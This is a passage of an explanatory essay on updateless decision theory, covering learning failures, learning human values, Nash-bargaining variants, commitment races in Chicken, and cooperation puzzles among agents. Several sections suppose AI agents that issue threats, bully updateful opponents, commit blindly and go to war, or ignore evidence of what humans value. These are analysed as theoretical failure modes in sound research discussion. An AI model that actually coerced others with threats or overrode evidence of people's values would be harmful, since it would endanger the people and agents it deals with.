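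Updateful agents with broad priors can also fail to learn. Another of Demski's readers gave the example of a believer who expects God to reward her after death for never eating apples. Nothing she sees in her lifetime counts against this, so updating does not help. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves a similar result for AIXI, an idealised updateful agent that considers every computable environment. The proof picks an arbitrary policy and assigns high prior probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. While the agent follows the policy, its observations fit both this environment and the normal ones, so it never learns that deviating would go unpunished. With a suitable prior of this kind, AIXI will follow the chosen policy as long as the policy's expected future reward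 stays above a small threshold.

An agent can sometimes escape this trap by experimenting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Such an agent will sooner or later break the rule and see that nothing terrible happens. Experimenting does not help with Lizard World, because the updateless agent already knows it is on Earth and has nothing left to learn from an experiment. Demski therefore considers Lizard World a harder problem than the believer's. He adds that a preference for simple hypotheses would not especially exclude the lizards, and that the agent would still give them the same prior weight if its designers corrected it when it misjudged the value of an action.

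Unbounded utility is a worse problem, because it can leave the agent with no basis for comparing policies. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) studies an agent that gives positive probability to every computable environment and whose utility can be pushed past any limit by some program. Some programs produce numbers that grow faster than any computable formula, while the prior's probabilities shrink no faster than a computable formula allows. Infinitely many environments therefore offer a utility larger than one divided by their own probability. Each of these adds at least 1 to the expected utility of any policy, so the total is infinite or undefined.

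Updating does not prevent this, because de Blanc builds the troublesome environments to match everything the agent has seen so far. An updateless agent also has to count the environments that its observations have ruled out.

A limit on utility reduces the damage. If no outcome can be worth more than $1 billion to the agent, a one-in-a-million Lizard World can add at most $1,000 to the value of refusing, so the agent pays Omega. Lizard Worlds would need a total probability of about five in a million to make it refuse. At one in a million, the lizards could still control any decision worth less than $1,000 to the agent on Earth, which would include most of the decisions a person makes in a day. Diffractor limits the total influence that other choices can have on any one node, which restricts the problem in a similar way, and Demski credits that work with some progress on it.

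### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two conditions that would require an agent to learn. Let P₀ be its prior and Pₙ the probabilities it would have if it updated on its first n observations.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at time t, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.

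The learning-UDT condition includes n = 0, so the agent must eventually meet it for its original prior as well as for every updated one. This is impossible in the weekly mugging, because paying every week is best under P₀, while refusing is best under P₁, which includes the news that the coin landed tails. An agent can meet the condition only if the same decisions eventually become best under its original and updated probabilities, which requires a prior that limits how long cross-branch effects can last.

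Demski himself raises the objection that reality may contain lasting cross-branch effects, and that an agent whose prior excludes them would then be deluded. He grants for the sake of argument that reality permits both the weekly mugging and Lizard World. In a footnote, he compares the restriction to the common assumption in learning theory that the environment contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes this of the real world, but an agent that might die from any experiment can't safely explore. He also suspects that a limited agent could meet the restriction without being specially designed to, since it can believe in only finitely many correlations at a time.

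Eventual Learning changes the decision theory instead of the prior. Suppose the agent's working prior always lags ten weeks behind its observations. In the weekly mugging, it pays ten times and then stops. It has lost $1,000 because the coin landed tails, and would have won $100,000 if it had landed heads. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the same agent would pay every week, because it would never have updated on the latest toss when it decided. Demski wants an agent to behave roughly this way in both cases.

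The drawback is dynamic inconsistency. If Omega announced that the coin had landed tails and came back for the money eleven weeks later, the agent would refuse to pay, although before the toss it would have wanted to bind itself to pay. Demski replied in 2024 that UDT had no tiling theorem either. The 2025 theorems weaken that reply, but only for agents that meet the theorems' strong assumptions.

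Eventual Learning also doesn't specify how quickly an agent must learn. An agent with f(t) = t satisfies it and is completely updateful. An agent with a very long lag also satisfies it, but might obey the lizards for most of its existence. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that applications of UDT implicitly assume the agent has learned what problem it faces. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and he leaves open which priors would let ordinary UDT satisfy it.

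In a December 2025 comment on the post, Kosoy agreed that no agent can both learn and remain perfectly updateless, because learning eventually means giving up on branches that turned out not to be real. Kosoy thinks an agent should be updateless about physics but learn about logic. The condition Kosoy uses to express this probably implies something like Eventual Learning, though Kosoy has not proved it.

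### Which prior is the right one?

In a dialogue by Demski, a character defends UDT by arguing that an agent has no better guide than its own prior. The character cites a result by the philosopher Ben Levinstein that an agent tends to rate its own beliefs highest when it compares possible beliefs by how well they would serve its later decisions. Demski answers that this result applies only to beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same about the beliefs she will have next year.

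The character replies that Alice should then treat those beliefs as observations and plan a response to each. Demski doubts that she has the capacity to do this, because next year's beliefs may be at least as detailed as her present ones, and she would have to consider every form they might take.

He then supposes that engineers know exactly what humans value and how to build a working UDT agent, and only need to choose its prior. A very broad prior would lead the agent to sacrifice human interests for the sake of worlds that nobody believes in. A very well-informed prior would make it miss trades between branches that people would endorse. The character suggests using humanity's own prior, but nobody knows precisely what that is. Suppose the engineers have narrowed it down to two candidates. A superintelligent AI could find out which is correct, but would cause a catastrophe if it acted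 on an even mixture of the two. The engineers would want it to find out and then update. Demski thinks people are in the same position about themselves, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

This raises the question of what makes a prior correct. Someone who knew enough about a coin toss that landed tails could have predicted tails with certainty. Demski suggests calling a toss fair if the agent can naturally see it as one of a series in which about half the tosses land heads and the agent can find no pattern to exploit.

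A reader doubted that the engineers' problem requires updating. Suppose one envelope holds $100, another causes a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation will reveal which is which. An ordinary UDT agent with enough time does the calculation and opens the envelope with the $100, because "open whichever envelope the calculation identifies" is the best policy. Demski agreed that some cases work this way, but used an example about values to describe others that don't.

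### Puppies and rainbows

People find it hard to write down everything they care about, so many researchers expect that a powerful AI would have to learn human values from evidence. Even an AI that simply believed what people told it would be learning in this sense. In *Geometric UDT*, a 2025 post, Demski asks whether an updateless AI could learn human values from evidence.

Suppose its designers know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and consider the two equally likely. If humans value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth only 90, because puppies are harder to make. The other product is worth nothing in either case. The AI will learn which hypothesis is true within three seconds of being switched on. Its four policies have these expected values:

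| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0.5 × 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 0.5 × 100 | 50 |
| Make whichever humans do not value | 0 | 0 |
| Make whichever humans value | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 | 95 |

UDT chooses the last policy, as it did with MacAskill's sandwiches, so the AI learns what humans value and acts on it.

The calculation assumes that each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true. Demski calls a hypothesis that also assigns value to what happens in other worlds a "nosy neighbor", a name he credits to Diffractor. If the puppy hypothesis is a nosy neighbor, then in a world where humans value puppies, they also care how many puppies the AI would have made in a world where humans valued rainbows.

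Demski argues that nosy values are hard to exclude, strange as they may sound. A utility function scores a world by the facts in it, and those facts can include what would have happened in another world. Someone in the puppy world might simulate the rainbow world in detail, or mathematics might contain an accurate description of it. The Game of Life is a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules, and people who care about its patterns even when no computer is running it already have nosy values. Beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose a person in the puppy world cares only about her own world, but believes that Omega simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies in hers according to what it sees. She then has reason to care what the AI would do in the rainbow world.

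Suppose both hypotheses are nosy and value the other world as much as their own:

| Policy | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make whichever humans do not value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make whichever humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

UDT now always makes rainbows, even if the AI is switched on and finds conclusive evidence that humans value puppies, because that evidence does not change the prior the AI used to choose its policy.

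No choice of prior makes learning better than both fixed policies, because its value is always exactly halfway between theirs. Learning can also lose when the hypotheses are only partly nosy. If each hypothesis gives the other world w times the weight of its own, always making rainbows is worth 50 × (1 + w) and learning is still worth 95, so rainbows win when w is more than 0.9. If puppies were worth only 10, learning would be worth 55, and rainbows would win when w is more than 0.1. The higher the payoff under one hypothesis relative to the other, the less nosy that hypothesis has to be to win in both worlds.

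Demski says that the same problem affects learning which prior is correct, because one can treat the true values as another fact about the world that the agent is uncertain of. A designer could give nosy hypotheses zero probability, but Demski is reluctant to do that because human values may be nosy.

### Bargaining among hypotheses

His alternative treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation, an approach that Garrabrant and Diffractor had suggested. Demski had tried a rough version of it in 2024. Omega asks for $100 up to five times, always on the same coin, and the agent starts with $500. Demski multiplied the agent's final wealth after heads by its final wealth after tails and looked for the largest product:

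| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. This departs from UDT less than it seems to, because maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so an ordinary updateless agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would also pay twice. The result also depends on assuming that the agent would end up with $0 in each branch if no agreement were reached. An agent that simply refused would have $500 in both branches, and if that were the fallback, the agent in the tails branch would have no reason to accept a deal that left it with less.

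Geometric UDT spells out what happens without a deal. It uses the solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash proposed. As *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains, each party to a Nash bargain starts by identifying the best outcome it could get if it worked alone. Demski's version has three steps:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂, and so on.
2. Take as the fallback, π₀, the policy that an updateful agent would follow.
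3. Choose the policy π that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over the fallback:

(E[U ∣ H₁, π] − E[U ∣ H₁, π₀]) × (E[U ∣ H₂, π] − E[U ∣ H₂, π₀]) × …

Under this rule, expected utility under each hypothesis should be at least as high as it would be with an updateful agent. Demski also suggests weighting each hypothesis's gain by its probability, so that the result depends less on how one divides the prior into hypotheses.

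In the example with nosy hypotheses, the fallback is to make whatever humans value, which gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Always making rainbows would raise the rainbow hypothesis's score by 100 and lower the puppy hypothesis's by 90. Always making puppies would do the reverse. Mixing the policies does not help, because any gain for one hypothesis brings a proportional loss for the other. The best available product of gains is zero, and the fallback achieves it, so the agent can keep the updateful policy and learn. The policy of making whatever humans do not value also scores zero, so the agent needs a rule that breaks ties in favour of the fallback.

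Deals become possible when each world is better suited to making what is valued in the other. Suppose rainbows are worth 200 if made in the puppy world and puppies are worth 180 if made in the rainbow world, with the other figures as before. Swapping raises the value under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 180 and under the rainbow hypothesis from 100 to 200. The product of the gains is 90 × 100 = 9,000, the highest available, so the agent swaps. Ordinary UDT would make the same trade.

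A policy chosen by Nash bargaining can't be improved under one hypothesis without being made worse under another, so it maximises expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this a "fair" prior, as opposed to the agent's honest one. In the nosy example, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47%. All four policies then have an expected utility of about 94.7, so learning is tied for best with the other three.

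### Where the bargain breaks down

One pair of exactly opposed hypotheses is enough to stop the negotiation. Suppose the AI also thinks humans might want as many statues as possible, or might want as few as possible. Any policy that does better than the fallback under one of these hypotheses does worse under the other, so a deal that does worse under neither must have a gain of zero under both. The swap that scored 9,000 now scores 9,000 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as the fallback, so the agent has no reason to make it.

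If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, any policy that improves on the fallback under one hypothesis is worse than the fallback under the opposite one. Demski expects this to be common for systems that use machine learning, which may consider a very wide range of utility functions. He suggests that the agent might bargain only on behalf of a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the true human values, but he doesn't say how to choose one.

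A reader of *Geometric UDT* noticed a simpler fault in the formula. If a policy leaves each of two hypotheses 50 below its fallback, the product is (−50) × (−50) = 2,500, so the formula ranks the policy above the fallback even though it is worse under both hypotheses. The agent can avoid this by excluding every policy that leaves any hypothesis below its fallback.

With that repair, how one divides the prior into hypotheses determines much of what the agent is updateless about. In the original counterfactual mugging, if "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses and the fallback is to refuse, paying would gain $10,000 under heads but lose $100 under tails, so the agent never pays. If a single hypothesis covers both results of a fair coin, paying raises its expected value by $4,950, and the agent pays. The agent is updateless within each hypothesis but can pursue gains across hypotheses only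 if there is no loss under any of them.

Lizard World shows the same effect. Suppose Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses. If the lizards reward an agent that burns money on Earth, the agent keeps its money, because burning it would leave the agent worse off under the Earth hypothesis than the fallback would. But the lizards in Demski's original example reward updateful behaviour, which the fallback already provides. Paying Omega would then leave the agent worse off under the Lizard World hypothesis, so the agent refuses. It would refuse even if the reward were only $1 and the probability of Lizard World one in a million, whereas ordinary UDT would pay. The fallback protects the agent from strange demands, but it also lets improbable hypotheses block the gains from being updateless.

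### Is making rainbows a mistake?

One commenter questioned whether the nosy example needs a solution. If the values under both hypotheses apply equally to both worlds, the AI gains nothing by finding out which world it is in, and it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. On this view, the example seems wrong only because real people do not have the preferences it describes. They want the AI to follow a good process for finding out what they value, and a well-designed AI would do that instead of averaging over guesses.

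Demski agreed that the AI should make rainbows if an even split between puppies and rainbows is the best description of what people want. But he meant the split to describe people's uncertainty about true values that they cannot yet state. An AI that maximised their true values would then be best for them, and one that made only rainbows would be a catastrophe if they turned out to value puppies. He argued that people can know Geometric UDT is better by their true values without knowing what those values are.

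The numbers in the example do not support that argument as it stands. If humans value puppies, Geometric UDT is worth 90 and always making rainbows is worth nothing. But if they value rainbows and are nosy about it, Geometric UDT is worth 100 and always making rainbows is worth 200. Geometric UDT is at least as good in both cases only if one counts just what the AI makes in the actual world, which assumes that people's values are not nosy. The commenter had made much the same point, and Demski seemed to concede it in an earlier draft that he posted with his reply. Bargaining can, however, guarantee that people will do no worse than they would with an updateful AI, whichever hypothesis is true.

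Demski traced the disagreement to whether an agent should always maximise its best explicit estimate of expected utility. Someone who thinks it should will accept always making rainbows, but someone more worried about losing everything might prefer to plan for the worst case, as infra-Bayesian agents do. In the worst case, always making rainbows is worth nothing, while learning is worth at least 90. Demski mentioned this justification for learning but did not rely on it.

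Another commenter proposed changing the AI's goal so that it would want what it makes to match the values it observes in its own world and would not care about other worlds. That would restore learning, but it would also build in the assumption that human values are not nosy. Neither this change nor bargaining would help with values missing from the AI's prior, because bargaining only covers hypotheses that are in the prior.

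## What happens when several such agents deal with one another?

When hypotheses bargain inside one agent, the agent can carry out whatever policy the bargain selects. Separate agents have different priors, want different things and may never be able to agree on a plan. Copies of one agent, or any players who want the same outcomes, avoid most of these problems. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* also considers games in which some group of players can secure the best possible result for all its members at once. A stag hunt meets this condition even if each hunter is selfish, because both do best by hunting the stag together. The prisoner's dilemma does not, because each player's best result is the other's worst. The post favours treating that game as a bargaining problem, outside decision theory.

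### Chicken and the commitment race

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, use these payoffs for a driver called Alice:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | Between −1 and 0 | −1 |
| **Alice dares** | 0 | −10 |

If the other driver sees Alice throw her steering wheel out of the window, his best option is to swerve. Her refusal to respond to him helps her if he knows about it and can still respond to her.

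*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions, and so don't care whether someone bullied them into their present situation. Such an agent gives in to any threat it believes, and makes threats whenever it expects others to give in. Each agent therefore gains by committing itself before the others do. But in a game of chicken, if both drivers throw out their steering wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

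"Before" here refers to how much an agent has learned about its opponent when it decides, not to clock time. An agent can lose the race just by thinking, because working out that an opponent will never swerve has the same effect as seeing it throw out its steering wheel. The agent therefore has a reason to commit early, when it has thought least about what it is committing to.

Agents can end up in the same position without meaning to bully anyone. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each commit to punishing unfair demands, but one judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing $100, and the first AI values money at face value while the second values it at its square root. The Nash solution gives the first AI $66.67, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution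 gives the second $38.20. If each insists on its share, they go to war because their claims total $104.87, which is less than $5 over the amount available.

### When neither side can go first

An updateless agent does well in this race if its opponents update. It can adopt a policy of always daring because opponents will foresee this and swerve. It won't abandon the policy when it sees someone dare. Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that UDT therefore has an advantage over updateful agents, and can either bully them or refuse to be bullied.

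Two updateless agents can't both have the upper hand. Demski compares them to people who write their decisions on slips of paper without seeing each other's, which is a poor way to coordinate. Ordinary players can use their experience of how opponents behave, but an updateless agent chooses its policy before consulting any experience. Its task is also harder because it must choose a whole policy, not just an action. It has less time to do this because it wants others to take its policy into account when they choose theirs, and Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

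Extra computing power can even be a handicap. In the discussion below the post, a reader proposed an agent that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. Dai asked what a human should do against such an agent if it had vastly more computing power, and answered that the human should drive on, because the agent would simulate the human, find that out and swerve. An agent that simulates its predictor in Newcomb's problem is handicapped in the same way. Extra computing power does help in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where the player who can foresee the other's move wins.

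### An opponent who always dares

Macé and colleagues study a version of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor that moves first but foresees her policy perfectly and chooses its best reply. If she would swerve on seeing it dare, it dares, and she gets −1. If she would dare whatever it did, it swerves, and she gets 0. As with the transparent boxes, she gains by being ready to do something that would hurt her if she ever did it.

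Now suppose that there is a prior probability p that the predictor is "crazy", meaning that it dares no matter what Alice's policy is. This category includes predictors that dare by mistake. Her two main policies are then worth:

- Always dare: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p
- Swerve if the predictor dares: −1, whichever type it is

Swerving is better when p exceeds 10%. If p is 5%, always daring is worth −0.5, and Alice should dare even when she sees the predictor dare. If p is 20%, always daring is worth −2, and she should swerve. This is ordinary UDT, because her prior already includes the crazy type.

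### Conceiving of a possibility too late

Suppose instead that Alice has never considered that her opponent, a predictor, might be crazy. She is sure that a policy of always daring will make it swerve. Then the opponent dares, and she realizes for the first time that it might be crazy. Her awareness has grown, and she can't handle this by Bayesian updating because she never assigned the crazy type a probability that she could now revise. She needs a new prior that covers everything she can now conceive of.

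A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan, so Alice drives on, and if the predictor is crazy, she crashes. This approach is dynamically consistent, but Macé and colleagues consider it clearly undesirable for an agent whose prior left out something important. Sometimes it gives no answer, as when a player discovers halfway through a board game that the rules forbid the move she had planned.

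An open-minded updateless agent asks what prior it should have started with, given what it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that looks best from that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. If Alice thinks she should have given the two types of predictor equal weight, p is 1/2 and always daring is worth −5, so she swerves. If she thinks p should have been 1/20, she drives on. Open-mindedness differs from updating because an updateful Alice would swerve in both cases to avoid the car in front of her.

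The answer depends on how the agent sets its new prior, which the model takes as given. One proposal in the philosophical literature, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged when the agent discovers a new one. Critics reply that discovering a possibility can be evidence about the old ones. The rule also doesn't specify how much probability the new possibility should get, which is the only number that matters in Alice's case.

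### How an opponent can exploit an open mind

A normal predictor can turn Alice's open-mindedness against her. Her policy now needs an entry for the situation in which the predictor has dared and she has thought of the crazy type. If she would swerve there, a normal predictor foresees it and dares, precisely because daring will put the idea into her head. Suppose that, by her new prior, p is 1/5:

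| What Alice does once aware | Normal predictor (80%) | Crazy predictor (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | It swerves; she gets 0 | They crash; she gets −10 | −2 |
| Swerve | It dares; she gets −1 | It dares; she gets −1 | −1 |

Swerving is ex ante optimal, but it makes her exploitable. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some type of adversary does best by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have under its old plan. Daring makes her unexploitable, but it isn't ex ante optimal. Whenever p is above 1/10, no policy is both ex ante optimal and unexploitable.

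They therefore define two kinds of open-minded agent. One always follows the ex ante optimal policy under its revised prior. The other does so only if this wouldn't make it exploitable, and otherwise goes back to its old plan. They prefer the first because they think the second gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. The table supports their preference. By daring, Alice avoids a loss of 1 against the normal predictor, an average gain of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. But she also loses an extra 9 against the crazy one, an average loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8.

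This reasoning will satisfy someone who became updateless to follow the best policy, but not someone who mainly wanted to stop others from taking advantage of them. Even an agent of the preferred kind may later want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons: reconsidering takes too much computation, it might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, and other agents might respond better to a closed-minded agent. The last reason brings back the commitment race, since other agents may, for instance, find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

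A reader of a later discussion argued that open-mindedness can cope with this. If an agent knows of specific ways staying open-minded would harm it, it can include them in its revised prior, and closing its mind may then be the best choice under that prior. If it knows of none, it has no good reason to expect harm.

### Agents with different priors

Open-mindedness helps an agent that has overlooked a possibility, but not one that has considered it and judged it unlikely. Suppose two updateless drivers both have Alice's payoffs. Each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will dare no matter what, and a 95% chance that the other will foresee its policy and choose the best reply. Each expects −0.5 from always daring and −1 from swerving when dared, so both always dare. They crash and each gets −10, although each chose the best policy by its own prior.

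In 2024 Soto gave a general argument against the idea that superintelligent AIs would avoid conflict simply by being updateless. An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns about an opponent can avoid conflict with a stubborn one, but other agents can exploit that dependence by becoming stubborn. Whether the protection is worth the risk depends on how the agent expects others to behave, which an updateless agent judges from its prior. Agents with different priors will judge this differently, so they may adopt incompatible policies.

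Soto compared this to gambling, because an agent that commits early to being aggressive bets everything on its prior. It wins a great deal if others give way and loses a great deal if they don't. An updateful agent can avoid a crash by always choosing the best reply, but it might lose most of its resources to bullies. Soto didn't claim to know which kind would last longer.

Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no need to fear learning unless another agent would go out of its way to punish it for learning, at a loss to itself.

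Soto answered that the argument had never depended on fear, and that no rule determines, for every prior, when an agent should change its actions in response to what it learns. Each of the two drivers above, for example, can watch the other's car until they crash, but neither has a policy that uses what it sees. Yudkowsky's reply shows that information doesn't harm an agent as judged by the agent's own prior, but not that two agents with different priors will choose compatible policies.

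Soto thought it less than 50% likely that superintelligent agents would settle on the same form of updatelessness and coordinate easily, though this figure is a personal judgement. Soto pointed out that some tasks, such as beating a human at Go, become easier as an agent improves, while beating an exact copy of oneself stays just as hard. Bargaining seemed to Soto more like playing against a copy, because better bargainers find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to grab a larger share.

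### Making disagreements less costly

Yudkowsky has also questioned whether sensible agents would enter commitment races. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing. Suppose Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair, and his opponent claims to be committed to getting $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The opponent would then earn slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, which is less than a fair proposal would earn, however early the opponent committed.

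This response also limits the damage from honest disagreements about what is fair. If the opponent sincerely thought that $5.50 was fair, an agent following Yudkowsky's rule would refuse only about one time in eleven.

Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and still did not know how to turn this answer into a general decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that he had described properties a solution should have but had not derived one. Kokotajlo thought that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle such cases well, but worried that people might build AIs that follow the narrower textbook theories. Kokotajlo also noted that agents have a strong incentive to commit early only if they expect others to give in. An early threat is more likely to start a damaging fight when the other agents resist exploitation.

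*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), applies a similar idea to commitments that two sides make before looking at each other. The post argues that each side has time to choose a reasonable claim, because neither loses anything until it examines the other. The two claims may still overlap slightly, so each side also commits to a graded penalty.

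In the post's example, each side claims 51% of a pie. Each side destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The destruction stops when both are left with a share x that satisfies

x = 49 − ½ × (51 − x)

which gives x = 47. An overlap of two points therefore costs each side three points compared with an even split. Larger overlaps cost much more. If each side claimed 60% and applied the corresponding rule, each would end up with only 20%.

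The further penalty is there to discourage gambling. Without it, a side could claim 70% in the hope that the other had claimed only 30%, and would still keep 49% if the guess was wrong.

The author soon found a flaw that might be fatal. An agent seems to gain by adding an exception to its commitment, under which it gives way to any opponent that made itself immovable without knowing about the exception. The exception avoids damaging fights with such opponents, and it doesn't encourage others to become immovable, because it excludes anyone who does so to benefit from it. But if agents add this exception, opponents that commit early and blindly will win, and the race to commit first starts again. The author still thought graded penalties could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

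A reader of the post suggested that an agent should refuse even an immovable opponent, to punish the earlier decision to become immovable. That works only if the refusal somehow influences the earlier decision. The author could see how this might happen when the opponent can simulate the agent, but was less sure about opponents too simple to do so.

Another suggestion, from a reader of Soto's argument, was that Alice could choose a decision procedure that gives Bob his highest payoff when his own procedure visibly does its part in the joint plan Alice considers best for everyone. Bob would then have no reason to make himself stubborn. Soto answered that working out such a plan requires thinking about the other agents, which an agent in a commitment race may not dare to do. The suggestion would work if all the agents started out confident enough that the others would do their part.

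### Cooperating by proof

Agents that can read each other's code have another way to reach agreement. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other cooperates, and let P be the sentence "both players cooperate".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Each player then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and P is true.
3. PA can verify steps 1 and 2, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
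4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and both players cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which explains the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem, also explains how two agents can cooperate without simulating each other. Each agent cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it can't be exploited.

Demski doubts that this "handshake" can be made general. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* compares the proof search to an imaginary series of rounds in which the agent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Repeated games have very many equilibria, some of them terrible for everyone, so the agents still need a way to reach a good one. Demski suspects that reaching one takes learning, and therefore some updating, at least about logic. Different agents may not share a prior, and if they set aside what they had learned, they would lose the experience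 that might have brought their expectations into line.

### A minority that defects

Even if updateless agents manage to cooperate with one another, they may do worse than causal agents who live among them. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this among Dai's open problems under the name "2TDT-1CDT", after the version Dai first posted in August 2009.

In that version, Omega has built two AIs that follow timeless decision theory. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. You design a third AI, and Omega shows its code to the other two. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, without telling either which opponent it faces. The payoffs are:

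| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 6 | 1 |

If you submit a causal agent, it will defect. Each of Omega's AIs is equally likely to face your agent or the other AI, which will make the same choice it does. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 to each of them, and defecting is worth 1, so they cooperate. Your agent defects against the one it meets and gets 6. If you had submitted a timeless agent, all three would have cooperated, and yours would have got 5. So you should submit the causal agent, even if you follow timeless decision theory yourself.

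Something similar happens in a large population of UDT agents with a few CDT agents among them, if nobody can tell which are which. Let f be the fraction that follow CDT. A UDT agent that cooperates has an expected payoff of 5(1 − f). If it defected, the other UDT agents would too, and it would get 1. It therefore cooperates as long as f is below 80%. A CDT agent always defects and can expect 6(1 − f) + f = 6 − 5f.

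| Share of CDT agents | What UDT agents do | UDT agent's average | CDT agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Cooperate | 4.95 | 5.95 |
| 10% | Cooperate | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| 50% | Cooperate | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 90% | Defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As long as the UDT agents cooperate, CDT agents earn exactly 1 more than UDT agents. If 10% of the agents use CDT, a CDT agent has no reason to convert to UDT, because its average would fall from 5.50 to 4.50. A UDT agent has no reason to convert to CDT either. It expects the other UDT agents to reason as it does, so if it converted, they would too, and all of them would earn 1.

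The self-modification argument for UDT relies on cases where a causal agent would be glad to rewrite itself. In this puzzle the agent would rather stay as it is, which weakens the argument. Dai, discussing the puzzle, said this result takes away a major argument for UDT.

Some readers denied that there was anything to explain, since UDT agents try to earn as much as they can rather than earn more than their neighbours, and cooperating gets them 4.50 instead of 1. One critic added that the minority profits because it is concealed and its choices aren't linked to the majority's, so a lone UDT agent with slightly different code might defect too. Dai replied that defenders of UDT hope small differences in code won't break the link between agents' decisions. If such differences did break it, the cooperation would have little practical use, because real agents would seldom share exactly the same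 code.

Yudkowsky said in 2009 that the original puzzle falls outside the class of problems he designed timeless decision theory for, because Omega's AIs respond to how your AI decides and not only to what it does. He also wondered whether Omega's AIs should defect whenever someone submits a causal agent, so that nobody would want to submit one. Another contributor objected that this deters only designers who respond to incentives, and would not prevent a random mutation from producing a causal agent in a population of timeless ones.

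If agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, a CDT share of 10% would grow to about 12% in the next generation. It would keep growing until it passed 80%, when the UDT agents would start to defect and everyone would earn 1. A population of only UDT agents would keep earning 5 each. UDT agents that cared about their distant descendants might defect much sooner to stop CDT agents from spreading, but they would then be playing a much longer game than a single prisoner's dilemma.

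In 2026, a contributor revisiting the puzzle observed that the formal versions of UDT developed since 2009 were built for games in which all players have the same utility function. In the puzzle, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples, so their utility functions differ. Dai's calculation assumes that they will still treat their choices as linked, as two exact copies would, but none of those formal versions proves that they should.
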